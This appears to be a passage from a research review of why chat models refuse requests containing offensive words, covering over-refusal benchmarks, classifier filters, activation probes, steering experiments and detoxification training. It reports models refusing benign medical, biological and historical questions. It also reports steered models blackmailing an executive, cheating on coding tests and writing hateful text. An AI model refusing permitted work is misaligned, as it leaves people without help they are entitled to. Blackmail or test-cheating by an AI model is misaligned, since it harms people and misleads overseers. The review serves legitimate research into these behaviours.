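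Alarming words do not reliably lead to refusal, even in the models that refuse most. XSB includes 35 requests to translate an alarming sentence, such as "How to make a bomb". Like the student's question, these requests mention troubling language without using it for its usual purpose. Each of the four models fully or partly refused only one or two of them. All four answered every request for a definition or a basic fact, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. But Qwen2-VL refused 48% of the questions about historical events, such as one about the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre.

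Most of these tests use words like "kill" and "bomb", which suggest danger but aren't offensive. The results therefore mainly show whether a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, and a model could answer every XSTest question but still refuse the student's.

### Refusals caused by topic or by external filters

Some models refuse harmless requests that contain no offensive wording. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on twelve benign prompts about biological research, five times each, and the model refused 91.7% of the time. On a larger set that also included borderline prompts, it refused 97.2%, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. One alternative framing of the same prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

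Medical questions show a similar pattern. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that refusals lowered Fable 5's scores on several benchmarks, while three other models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 215 of which the other three models all answered correctly.

Other refusals come from classifiers that providers run separately from the model, which can block a request before the model answers it. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals by the provider, all for requests to four Claude models. The stated reason in 99.4% of them was a restriction on cyber content. These refusals blocked 80% of the test items for Claude Fable 5 and 41% for Fable 5.1.

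These controls can also interrupt harmless work on existing text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to label 100 exchanges between users and models, and Anthropic's content controls blocked 5 of them.

The difference can change the result of an over-refusal test. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests, Jordan found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused 6.2%. If the classifier acts first, 82.6% of the requests reached the model, and it refused 7.5% of those. Counting the blocked requests as model refusals would give 23.6%, about three times that rate. The results also don't show what the model would have done with the blocked requests.

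Filters probably do not explain the refusals of the interviews, because Zhu and colleagues ran the Llama models on university servers. Anyone who studies refusal through a commercial service needs to record whether the model or a filter refused.

### Why replies cannot identify the cause

Even when a refusal certainly comes from the model, its cause is hard to identify because offensive wording, topic and harm tend to occur together, including in the examples used to train models to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful training requests, removes the explicitly harmful words and calls the remaining cues "refusal triggers". A model may learn to associate these cues with refusal and then refuse harmless requests that contain them.

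In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers deliberately produced a similar effect by tying the refusals in the training data to one keyword. The models began to refuse harmless queries containing that word, while their responses to other queries stayed largely the same. The N-word may work like this in the interviews, because training could have linked it to refusal even if the model has no general representation of offence.

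*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that surface words can trigger refusal. But in a pre-registered comparison, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusal was much more closely associated with actual harm than with alarming vocabulary.

Comparing matched requests can narrow down why a model refuses. If a model refuses the student's question when it contains the slur but consistently answers it when a neutral word replaces the slur, the wording caused the refusal. If the model also refuses harmless questions that quote an insult containing no slur, a link between one slur and refusal cannot fully explain its behavior.

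However, matched requests cannot show whether the slur led to refusal through a representation of offence or through a judgement of harm. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from the model's activations.

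## Whether model activations match human ratings

Researchers can look for a property inside a model, without changing the model, by comparing its internal vectors with human ratings. Such studies give good evidence about valence, some about arousal and a little about tabooness. No published study appears to have compared a chat model's activations with norm ratings of offensiveness or tabooness.

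### Taboo words among a model's input vectors

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, by Jumbly Grindrod and Peter Grindrod, studied RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 model that fills in missing words and does not chat. Every language model starts with an input vector for each token, which is the same wherever the token appears. RoBERTa has 50,265 of these vectors, each made up of 768 numbers. The researchers sorted them into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors that are close together. The algorithm received no information about what the words mean, yet 67 of the clusters had a clear theme, such as clothing, cities or smells.

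The researchers then brought in the tabooness ratings that Reilly and colleagues had collected. RoBERTa's vocabulary contained 1,085 of the rated words. For each cluster, the question was whether its ratings looked like a random draw from all the ratings. Suppose the scale has *k* categories (seven for tabooness) and a share pⱼ of all rated words falls in category *j*. If a cluster has *m* rated words, of which Cⱼ fall in category *j*, the probability of drawing exactly those counts at random is

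P = m! / (C₁! × … × Cₖ!) × p₁^C₁ × … × pₖ^Cₖ

Any exact set of counts is improbable when *m* is large, so a low P means little by itself. The researchers made 100,000 random draws of the same size and calculated P for each. They called a cluster sensitive to tabooness if its P was lower than nearly all of these (p < 0.00005).

A simplified case with two categories shows how strict the test is. Suppose 10% of all rated words are highly taboo. If a cluster of ten rated words contains five highly taboo ones, P = 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.0015, which is too high for the cluster to pass. If it contains seven, P is about 0.000009, and the cluster passes.

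The researchers ran the same test on four other properties:

| Property | Rated words in the vocabulary | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity (how much a word sounds or looks like its meaning) | 8,909 | 9 |
| Tabooness | 1,085 | 6 |

One of the valence clusters contains words like "horrible" and "disgusting". Of its 340 rated words, 79% have a valence below 4 on a 9-point scale, compared with 18% of all rated words.

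The evidence on tabooness is weaker than it appears from the count of six clusters. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of them because each contains only one word with a taboo score. Three of the sensitive clusters are about medicine, sex and gender, and negative events such as "massacre" and "harassment", so topic may explain the result. Reilly and colleagues found that words on some of these topics tend to be more taboo, so sorting words by topic will produce some clusters with unusual taboo scores even if the vectors contain no separate information about tabooness. Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that a cluster may follow a related property instead. Their test also picks up clusters with unusually few taboo words.

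A better test would hold the topic fixed, for example by comparing clinical and vulgar words for the same body parts, although these words also differ in formality.

But the small number of clusters is weak evidence that tabooness is missing from the vectors. There were only about five words with taboo scores per cluster, compared with 44 with valence scores. K-means also groups words by their overall distance, so a property that varies along one direction among 768 dimensions could be present without forming its own clusters, and a probe might still find it.

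Even a clear result would be weak evidence about refusal, because RoBERTa does not answer requests. Its input vector for a slur is also the same whether someone shouts the word at a stranger or a student quotes it from a newspaper.

### Valence and arousal in activations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for valence from a chat model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They computed one vector per emotion by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. To reduce the influence of other properties, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

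The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Participants in a human study had rated 45 of the same emotions for valence and arousal. Across those 45, position on the first direction correlated at 0.81 with the valence ratings, and position on the second correlated at 0.66 with the arousal ratings. Both correlations are imprecise because the sample is small. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

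These correlations are more impressive than equally high ones from a probe would be, because principal component analysis does not use the human ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues still call the result unsurprising, and expect that a much simpler model of word meaning might show a similar structure. They also compared emotions rather than offensive words.

Another of their results suggests that valence and offensive language are hard to separate inside the model. They calculated which tokens each emotion vector makes more or less likely. The "angry" vector makes "fucking" more likely, along with "rage" and "fury", while the "happy" and "calm" vectors make "fucking" less likely. A direction found by contrasting swear words with neutral words would therefore probably overlap with the "angry" vector.

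Context affects activation along the emotion vectors, mostly in later layers. In one test, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling great. The early layers hardly distinguish the two doses, but in later layers the dangerous dose raises activation along the "terrified" vector. Similarly, when a user denies feeling an emotion, the early layers still respond to the emotion word, but the response drops to nearly zero in later layers. If context affects offensiveness the same way, a quoted slur and a slur used as an insult might produce similar activations in early layers and differ only in later ones.

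Valence can be read from the activations of many other models too. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives a valence direction from nine short stories and their paraphrases, and tests it in 14 models. The direction's correlation with a behavioural measure of valence was above 0.85 in seven of them, including all six sizes of Qwen3. Three older, smaller models showed no detectable match.

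In the broadest comparison with human ratings, *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, including valence, arousal and frequency. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled values and subtracted the result. The probes always did better when the word appeared in a sentence, even one as plain as "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The final layer was never the best place to read a property. Frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and valence in later ones. If offensiveness is also easier to read in later layers, this difference could help researchers tell a direction for rarity from one for offensiveness.

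None of the 58 properties is offensiveness or tabooness, possibly because of the size of the rating sets. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew the properties from a collection of 292 norms compiled by Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*. They kept only norms covering more than 4,600 words, and the tabooness list of Reilly and colleagues is much shorter. Tikhomirova and Wulff also caution that many of their properties overlap, so a successful probe for one may partly be detecting another.

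### Probes for toxicity and harmfulness

Probes can detect toxicity accurately, but researchers usually train them on an automatic classifier's scores. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. They averaged the model's activations over each response and trained probes on these averages to predict whether a classifier would score the response's toxicity at 0.5 or higher.

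They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random toxic response a higher score than a random non-toxic one. Guessing would give 0.5. After the researchers had trained the model further on toxic comments, in a run that did not involve probes, earlier probes had an AUC of 0.957 and newly trained ones 0.958. The figure was lower in another run, which used the classifier's scores to make the model less toxic. There, new probes reached only 0.770, perhaps partly because fewer toxic responses remained to learn from. Each result comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy. (Their main experiments, which train the model against its own probes, concern a different question.)

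These figures measure agreement with a classifier, not with people. The labels also omit how toxic a response is, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as toxic. They don't record who might be offended or how much people disagree. If the classifier mislabels a quoted slur as an attack, an accurate probe will reproduce the mistake. These probes also classify the model's own responses, whereas explaining refusal requires knowing how the model represents the user's request.

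Labelling individual words locates toxicity more precisely, but the labels can still depend on a classifier rather than on human ratings. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a method that deletes each token from a generated text in turn and has a classifier score the text again. A token counts as toxic if deleting it lowers the score enough.

Wehner and Fritz trained several probes on different samples and found that the probes' directions had low cosine similarity. Accurate probes can evidently have quite different directions, so a researcher can't assume that any one of these is the direction the model uses for toxicity.

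Probes for harmfulness have a different weakness, which is that they can respond to alarming wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether probes for harmful requests detect anything beyond the words in a prompt. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than the words alone. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A strong response to the student's question would therefore not prove that the model judged the question harmful.

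### A ranking of words by their link to refusal

The read-out in *Which Words a Model Fears* is the closest to a test of offensive words. The paper covers eight chat models and studies Qwen3.5-4B in most detail. The researchers added words to 96 prompts, using 24 pairs that each matched a harm word, such as "bomb", with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". They averaged the difference in activations just before the model's reply to get a direction, which they found to be associated with refusal.

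They then appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, and words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" scored lowest. "Bomb" was in the 97th percentile, below the sexual terms and slurs.

Offensive words score above weapon words on a direction derived from harm words, as expected if offensive wording feeds into the signal for refusal. But of the 24 harm words, the weapon words fit the direction worst, which may be why "bomb" ranks lower. Sexual terms also rank high, which tabooness explains at least as well as offensiveness.

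Norm ratings could help settle this, but the researchers compared their ranking only with a list of 561 "bad words", which doesn't measure how strongly each word offends people. A comparison with ratings would also have to account for how much the ranking depends on the prompts. When the researchers used 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, the new ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the first, and "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile. Rankings from the other seven models had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the first.

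A researcher who looked for the direction only at the slur itself would probably have missed it. When the researchers projected the activation of the word alone onto the direction, the correlation with the ranking was never above 0.04, even though a regression could predict a word's position in the ranking well from its input vector (a rank correlation of 0.78). The model adds the shift along this direction later, after processing the word.

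### Asking a model for ratings

Many studies have asked models to rate words, which is much easier than measuring their activations but tests only the models' answers.

Models often rate valence much as people do. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words, and both models' valence ratings correlated with human ratings above 0.90. Agreement with people is weaker over a wider range of properties. *Machine individuality* collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models on 14 scales, and the models' average correlations with human norms ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The models agreed with each other far more about valence than arousal. Differences in how particular models rated particular words made up 4.8% of the variance for valence and 22.6% for arousal.

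*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) compared how models and humans labeled the offensiveness of texts in five datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. In three datasets, the models' labels matched those of the remaining annotators better than an individual annotator's labels did. So models can often judge how offensive people will find a text, at least when asked.

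If a model rates offensiveness well when asked, that suggests the relevant information is available somewhere in the model. But the information may not lie along a single direction in the activations, and the model might compute an offensiveness score only when the prompt requests one.

A model may also match human ratings partly because it memorized them. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, point out that a model's training data may include the ratings used to evaluate it, and published norms are easy to find online. The model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it gave a rating, as it is for a refusal. Conde and colleagues also recommend a separate prompt for each word, because earlier words and answers can influence later answers, as they do with human raters.

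The opposite error is also possible, where a model represents something that its answers leave out. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention certain concepts. The models avoided the words, but probes could still recover the concepts from their activations. Similarly, a chat model might represent a slur as highly offensive but decline to rate it.

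Some researchers therefore collect both answers and activations. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) first prompts Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether words are positive or negative, then trains probes on every tenth layer, because the answers alone could reflect a superficial response to the prompt. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) has a useful design for studying offensive language, but it covers only answers. Five native speakers and the models rated derogatory Bangla expressions from 1 to 5. In other tasks, annotators recorded separately whether a model understood an expression, whether it repeated it and whether it refused. Measuring activations as well would show whether the models that refuse also represent the expressions as more offensive.

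### Why valence must be controlled for

A direction in a chat model might represent unpleasantness rather than offensiveness, even if projections onto it correlate strongly with human offensiveness ratings (for example, at 0.70).

A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after removing what a third one predicts about each. For a direction *d*, offensiveness *O* and valence *V*, it is

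r(d,O | V) = [r(d,O) − r(d,V) × r(O,V)] / √[(1 − r(d,V)²) × (1 − r(O,V)²)]

In this invented example, the correlation with valence is −0.75 for the direction and −0.80 for offensiveness. Their product is 0.60, so the numerator is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The denominator is √(0.4375 × 0.36), or about 0.40. The partial correlation is therefore about 0.25.

Controlling for valence removes most of the apparent match. Valence alone explains 64% of the variance in offensiveness, and adding the direction raises this only to about 66%. If the original correlation had been 0.60 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would have been exactly zero.

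Even a partial correlation of 0.25 may be too high, because human valence ratings contain some noise, and controlling for a noisy measure doesn't fully remove the effect of valence. If 10% of the variance in the valence ratings is noise, correcting for it reduces the partial correlation to about 0.10. A direction that represented only valence could therefore still show a small positive partial correlation with offensiveness.

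A mislabelled direction can also make steering results misleading. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) links steering along valence and arousal to changes in refusal, so if a valence direction were mislabelled as offensiveness, steering along it could appear to show that offensiveness causes refusal.

### The missing test

A proper comparison is already possible, because Sulpizio and colleagues provide the ratings and researchers can read the activations of the many chat models with open weights. A researcher could put each rated word in a plain sentence and record the model's activations at every layer, both at the word and just before the reply. They could then train a linear probe on some of the words to predict offensiveness ratings from the activations, and test it on the rest.

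The main technical difficulty is the small number of words. Each laboratory's list has at most 378 words, 252 of them taboo, while an activation in a model such as Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers. A probe with no penalty on its weights could therefore fit the training words' ratings perfectly, even if the ratings were shuffled, so only its predictions for new words can show whether the activations match human ratings.

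The number of words also limits the precision of the answer. With 252 taboo words, a partial correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.36. That interval excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the direction adds a little or a moderate amount beyond valence. Combining the English-speaking samples would narrow it only where they contribute different words.

The researcher should run the same test on the base version of the model, before chat training. If the probe works equally well there, the representation probably came from learning to predict text rather than from refusal training. If offensiveness is much easier to read in the chat version, later training may have strengthened the representation, perhaps because many of the requests the model learned to refuse contained offensive language.

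Finally, the researcher applies the probe to whole requests matched for harmfulness, such as the two versions of the student's question. If offence contributes to refusal, the model should refuse more often when the offensiveness reading is higher. If the reading rises with the slur but refusals stay the same, that would suggest the model represents the offence without acting on it.

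## Changing sentiment and toxicity features inside a model

Nobody appears to have fitted a direction to human offensiveness ratings and then changed it inside a chat model. The closest experiments change a model's internal representations of sentiment, emotion, slurs or toxicity. Most measure how the model's text changes, and only a few measure how often the model refuses.

### Sentiment and good news

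In an early experiment of this kind in 2023, Tigges and colleagues had a small language model label film reviews as positive or negative, then ablated the sentiment direction from its activations. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Since guessing gets 50%, a loss of that size would reduce an accuracy of 90% to about 60%.

Part of the lost information was stored at commas. Ablating the direction only there reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, nearly half of the total loss. The model collects the sentiment of a clause at a neutral token, such as a punctuation mark, and later layers read it from there, which Tigges and colleagues call summarization. If models store offence in the same way, removing it only at the slur may leave a usable copy a few tokens later.

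The same paper shows that a weak result can come from a poorly chosen direction. The researchers made 460 pairs of one positive and one negative phrase, and swapped the sentiment value within each pair. The swap reversed 17.4% of the model's answers when the direction was a difference in means, 53.5% when it was trained specifically to change the output, and 0.6% when it was random. Yet in GPT-2 small, the first two kinds of direction sorted words into positive and negative with similar accuracy (80% and 86%).

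A model that seems to respond to sentiment may be responding to the topic instead. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, controlled for this with 100 sets of three prompts, each set about a single event. In one set, a user has been accepted into a PhD program, has been rejected from it, or has received an email about it. Venkatesh gave the prompts to three small chat models and scored their next-word predictions. The score was the average log-probability of warm words such as "congratulations" minus the average for flat or negative ones such as "noted" and "sorry".

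Compared with the neutral version, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69% of the sets for Llama 3.2 1B, 80% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% for Qwen2.5-3B. If only the topic mattered, both would move the score in the same direction. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but random, independent changes would produce this pattern only 25% of the time, so the 50% baseline understates the result.

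The control rules out topic as the explanation, but the model could still be reacting to single words, because the two versions differ in little besides "accepted" and "rejected". Venkatesh also copied activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral one, one layer at a time. Copying had its largest effect 14–27% of the way through the model for bad news, and 53–66% of the way through for good news. Venkatesh's explanation is that early layers pick up distinctive words such as "rejected", while a warm reply requires more context.

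Steering with the good-news direction also made warm words more likely after neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book. These models therefore have a valence direction that affects the tone of their replies. This score could not show whether the direction also affects refusal, because "sorry" may begin either a condolence or a refusal.

### Emotions and preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers to do. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

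Next, they added an emotion vector to the tokens that named half the activities and left the other half alone. They repeated this with 35 vectors. The "hostile" vector lowered the steered activities' scores by an average of 303 points, and "blissful" raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 15% with "hostile" and 77% with "blissful".

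The researchers had also measured how strongly each vector's natural activation correlated with the model's preferences. These measurements predicted the effect of steering well, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors. So these directions both predicted the preferences and controlled them, unlike the gambling direction that Walsh and Barkett tested.

The "hostile" vector was applied to the description of the activity, so it may have made the activity itself seem hostile, which would explain why the model chose it less often. An offensive word in a request might have a similar effect. But the model had to answer A or B, so the experiment could not show whether it would have declined the activity. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of an activation, compared with at most a tenth in the same study's blackmail tests.

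The study's emotions include "offended" and "insulted", but its finding closest to refusal is about "angry". In one transcript, a user asks how to maximize engagement among young, low-income players who spend heavily on a game with chance-based mechanics. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms in its reasoning. Its activation was somewhat lower during the refusal and much lower when the model offered other help. In transcripts from the model's training, the vector was also active when the model refused to design features that exploit children.

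The gambling request used ordinary business language, so the vector was evidently responding to harm rather than rude wording. It may still play no part in the refusal, since the researchers only measured the vector in these transcripts and did not change it. They also picked their examples from the 50 transcripts, out of more than 6,000, that activated each vector most. These examples don't show how often harmful requests activate "angry", or how often the model refuses when that vector is inactive.

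Steering the model towards "angry" made its replies harsher, and steering it away from "calm" had a similar effect. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the steered model swore at them and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Stronger steering can reduce a behavior that weaker steering increased. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate at first, but at higher strengths the rate fell because the model told the whole company about the affair instead.

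Steering can also change what a model does without changing its tone. Across the range of strengths tested, the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated in calm, ordinary prose, so a researcher who scored only the offensiveness of the text would have missed the effect.

### Forcing a slur feature high

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test of a feature for offensive language. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that had already had safety training, and found features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs. They tested one related to hatred and slurs by clamping it, which means holding it at a fixed value whatever the input, at 20 times the highest value they had observed.

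The model wrote a racist screed, then a condemnation of it, then more racist text. It wrote, "That's just racist hate speech from a deplorable bot". It also wrote that it was biased and should be removed from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found the response unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

The feature can cause hateful text, but its effect on refusal is uncertain. The model condemned the text after writing it, whereas a refusal would have come before it. Safety training may have caused the condemnation by teaching the model to reject hateful text wherever it appears, including in its own reply. Alternatively, the feature may cover both hate speech and discussion of hate speech, since many features in the study respond to both examples of a concept and abstract discussion of it. In that case, forcing the feature high could produce both kinds of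 text without any conflict.

The paper gives one example of this and does not report how often the model wrote self-condemning text. Twenty times the maximum is also far outside the range that occurs in normal use. Templeton and colleagues caution that the result does not mean the model would normally write racist text.

A related feature affects a model's behavior as well as its language. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied GPT-4o after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers found an SAE feature they labelled "toxic persona". Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the badly trained versions suppressed them. They chose each steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, which makes the result easier to trust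 than one from steering a feature to 20 times its maximum.

Both experiments are evidence against a simple version of the idea that offence causes refusal. Raising a toxicity-related feature made the model write hateful text or give bad answers. If the feature also contributes to a refusal signal, that effect was too weak, or came too late, to prevent these outputs.

### Steering away from toxic text

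Most other work in this area tries to reduce toxicity, which is called detoxification. The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of text openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. Researchers often take its 1,199 hardest openings, have the model write 20 tokens after each, and score the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1 with the classifier Detoxify.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They fed in a list of profane and derogatory terms, noted which SAE features activated, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight features per layer.

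Setting a feature to zero lowered the toxicity score only moderately, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtracting the feature's direction at every token lowered it much more, because this can push the activations well past the point where the feature is absent. At the highest strength, GPT-2's toxicity was close to zero and Gemma's was 0.11. Other researchers, using the same openings and classifier, measured 0.488 for Gemma without steering.

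Steering GPT-2 to a low score also damaged its fluency. At a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all of its output was incoherent, according to a judge model that rated 250 samples. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same in most settings. Both models kept most of their ability on standard benchmarks, losing at most about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma. Goyal and colleagues infer that steering made it hard for GPT-2 to choose replacement words but left its knowledge intact.

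They also tried a larger SAE for Gemma, with 65,000 features instead of 16,000. The toxicity score after steering was 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller one, because the larger SAE had split broad toxic features into narrow ones. Steering with the sum of the narrow features reduced the gap to 0.01. So if changing one "offensive language" feature has no effect, the reason may simply be that the model represents offence with several features.

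More selective methods can do less damage. *GAPS* (2026) steers only when needed, based on the text so far, and only along some dimensions of the activations. At equal toxicity, this preserved substantially more of Gemma 3 4B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than steering everywhere did. It made little difference on Qwen3-1.7B.

The results depend on which parts of the model are changed, as well as how strongly. *CausalDetox* (2026) intervenes on attention heads, the units within an attention block. Removing heads ranked by their estimated causal effect lowered toxicity steadily and kept perplexity stable (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Removing heads ranked by how well a probe could read toxicity from them had erratic effects, and removing 36 of them made perplexity much worse. Again, the parts where toxicity was easiest to read were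 not the best parts to change.

### How preference training lowers toxicity

Developers usually reduce toxicity by training the model instead of steering it. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one and penalizes large departures from the original model.

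*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave the first detailed account of how direct preference optimization (DPO) affects toxicity inside a network. It found vectors in the later MLP layers that promote toxic words. DPO leaves these vectors in place but makes small changes elsewhere that keep the model's activations away from the regions that trigger them. On this account, the model writes toxic text less often but can still write it.

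Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is a fixed vector for neuron *i*, and mᵢ is how active the neuron is on the current token. If ŵ is the unit direction of a toxicity probe, each neuron adds mᵢ(vᵢ · ŵ) to the toxicity of the activations. Training can therefore lower toxicity by reducing the activity of neurons whose vectors point toward toxicity, or by raising the activity of neurons whose vectors point away from it. For example, if vᵢ · ŵ is −0.5, a neuron with an activity of −0.2 adds 0.10 to the total. If training raises its activity to 0.1, it subtracts 0.05.

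To find out which neurons matter, Yang and colleagues took each model before DPO and fixed chosen neurons at their average activity after DPO. The first set contained the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly towards toxicity. The second contained every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, divided into four groups by the direction of the vector and the sign of the activity. The table shows the Detoxify scores on the 1,199 hard openings.

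| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect of DPO. The four groups account for nearly all of the effect in Llama and Gemma, and for more than 100% of it in the other two models. These shares are less surprising given that the groups contain 52–58% of all neurons and leave out those whose contribution to toxicity rose. The result still shows that DPO works through many small changes that partly cancel out, rather than by switching off a few toxic neurons.

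DPO also made Llama worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly doubling its perplexity from about 7 to 15. Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO by shifting neurons' activity directly, without training. One setting gave Llama the same toxicity score as DPO and kept its perplexity at about 7, but the model's text overlapped less with real Wikipedia text (an F1 score of 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO and 0.225 originally).

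Other work also indicates that toxicity is widely spread within models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning method to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers at once. Anyone trying to remove offensiveness from a model may face the same difficulty.

Wehner and Fritz used a probe to choose the training examples. For each of 10,000 toxic comments, they had Gemma-3-1B write five responses, then treated the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. After DPO, the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 15% with an average of ten probes and to 11% with an ordinary text classifier instead of a probe. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 in all three cases. With only 100 test prompts, a gap of three or four points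 between methods could easily be noise.

A second method added the probe's score as a penalty during ordinary training on toxic comments, but it barely worked. Training raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it.

The DPO runs also show that a model can write less toxic text while toxicity remains easy to read from its activations. Newly trained probes still had an AUC of 0.926 after the model was trained on one probe's choices, and 0.992 after it was trained on ten probes' choices. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the training had removed toxic processing or only stopped it from reaching the output.

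A good internal representation of toxicity may make toxic output easier to reduce. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on text with different amounts of toxic material. Models trained on more toxic text classified such text better and represented toxicity in features that overlapped less with others. They also wrote more toxic text before detoxification, but detoxification worked better on them, up to a certain amount of toxic training data.

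### Milder text and refusal are different effects

A lower toxicity score does not show that a model refuses more. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 replies are toxic. One method turns 30 of them into polite answers, and another turns the same 30 into refusals. Both leave ten toxic replies, but only the second makes the model refuse more often. A third method could reach the same score by producing gibberish. *CircuitSteer* (2026) illustrates this with real outputs and warns that equal reductions in toxicity can come from text that is safer, more evasive or less coherent.

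*RealToxicityPrompts* cautions that its toxicity scores may rely too much on particular words, and so miss subtle bias and flag harmless text. A method that only suppresses swear words could therefore look more successful than it is.

One small test resembles the student's question about the slur. Goyal and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about the history of a swear word and about why racial slurs are harmful. They then repeated the questions while steering the model away from toxic features, only at tokens where those features were active. The steered model answered much as before, except that it censored or garbled some of the offensive words. This is a clear case of milder text without refusal. But the unsteered model had also answered, so the test could not show whether the steering removes refusal. The researchers also judged the replies by reading them, without counting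 outcomes.

Most detoxification work targets what the model is about to write, not what the user has written, and the model may represent offensiveness in the two along different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly perpendicular directions. If offensiveness works the same way, steering along a direction derived from a model's own toxic output would hardly affect how the model represents a slur in the user's request.

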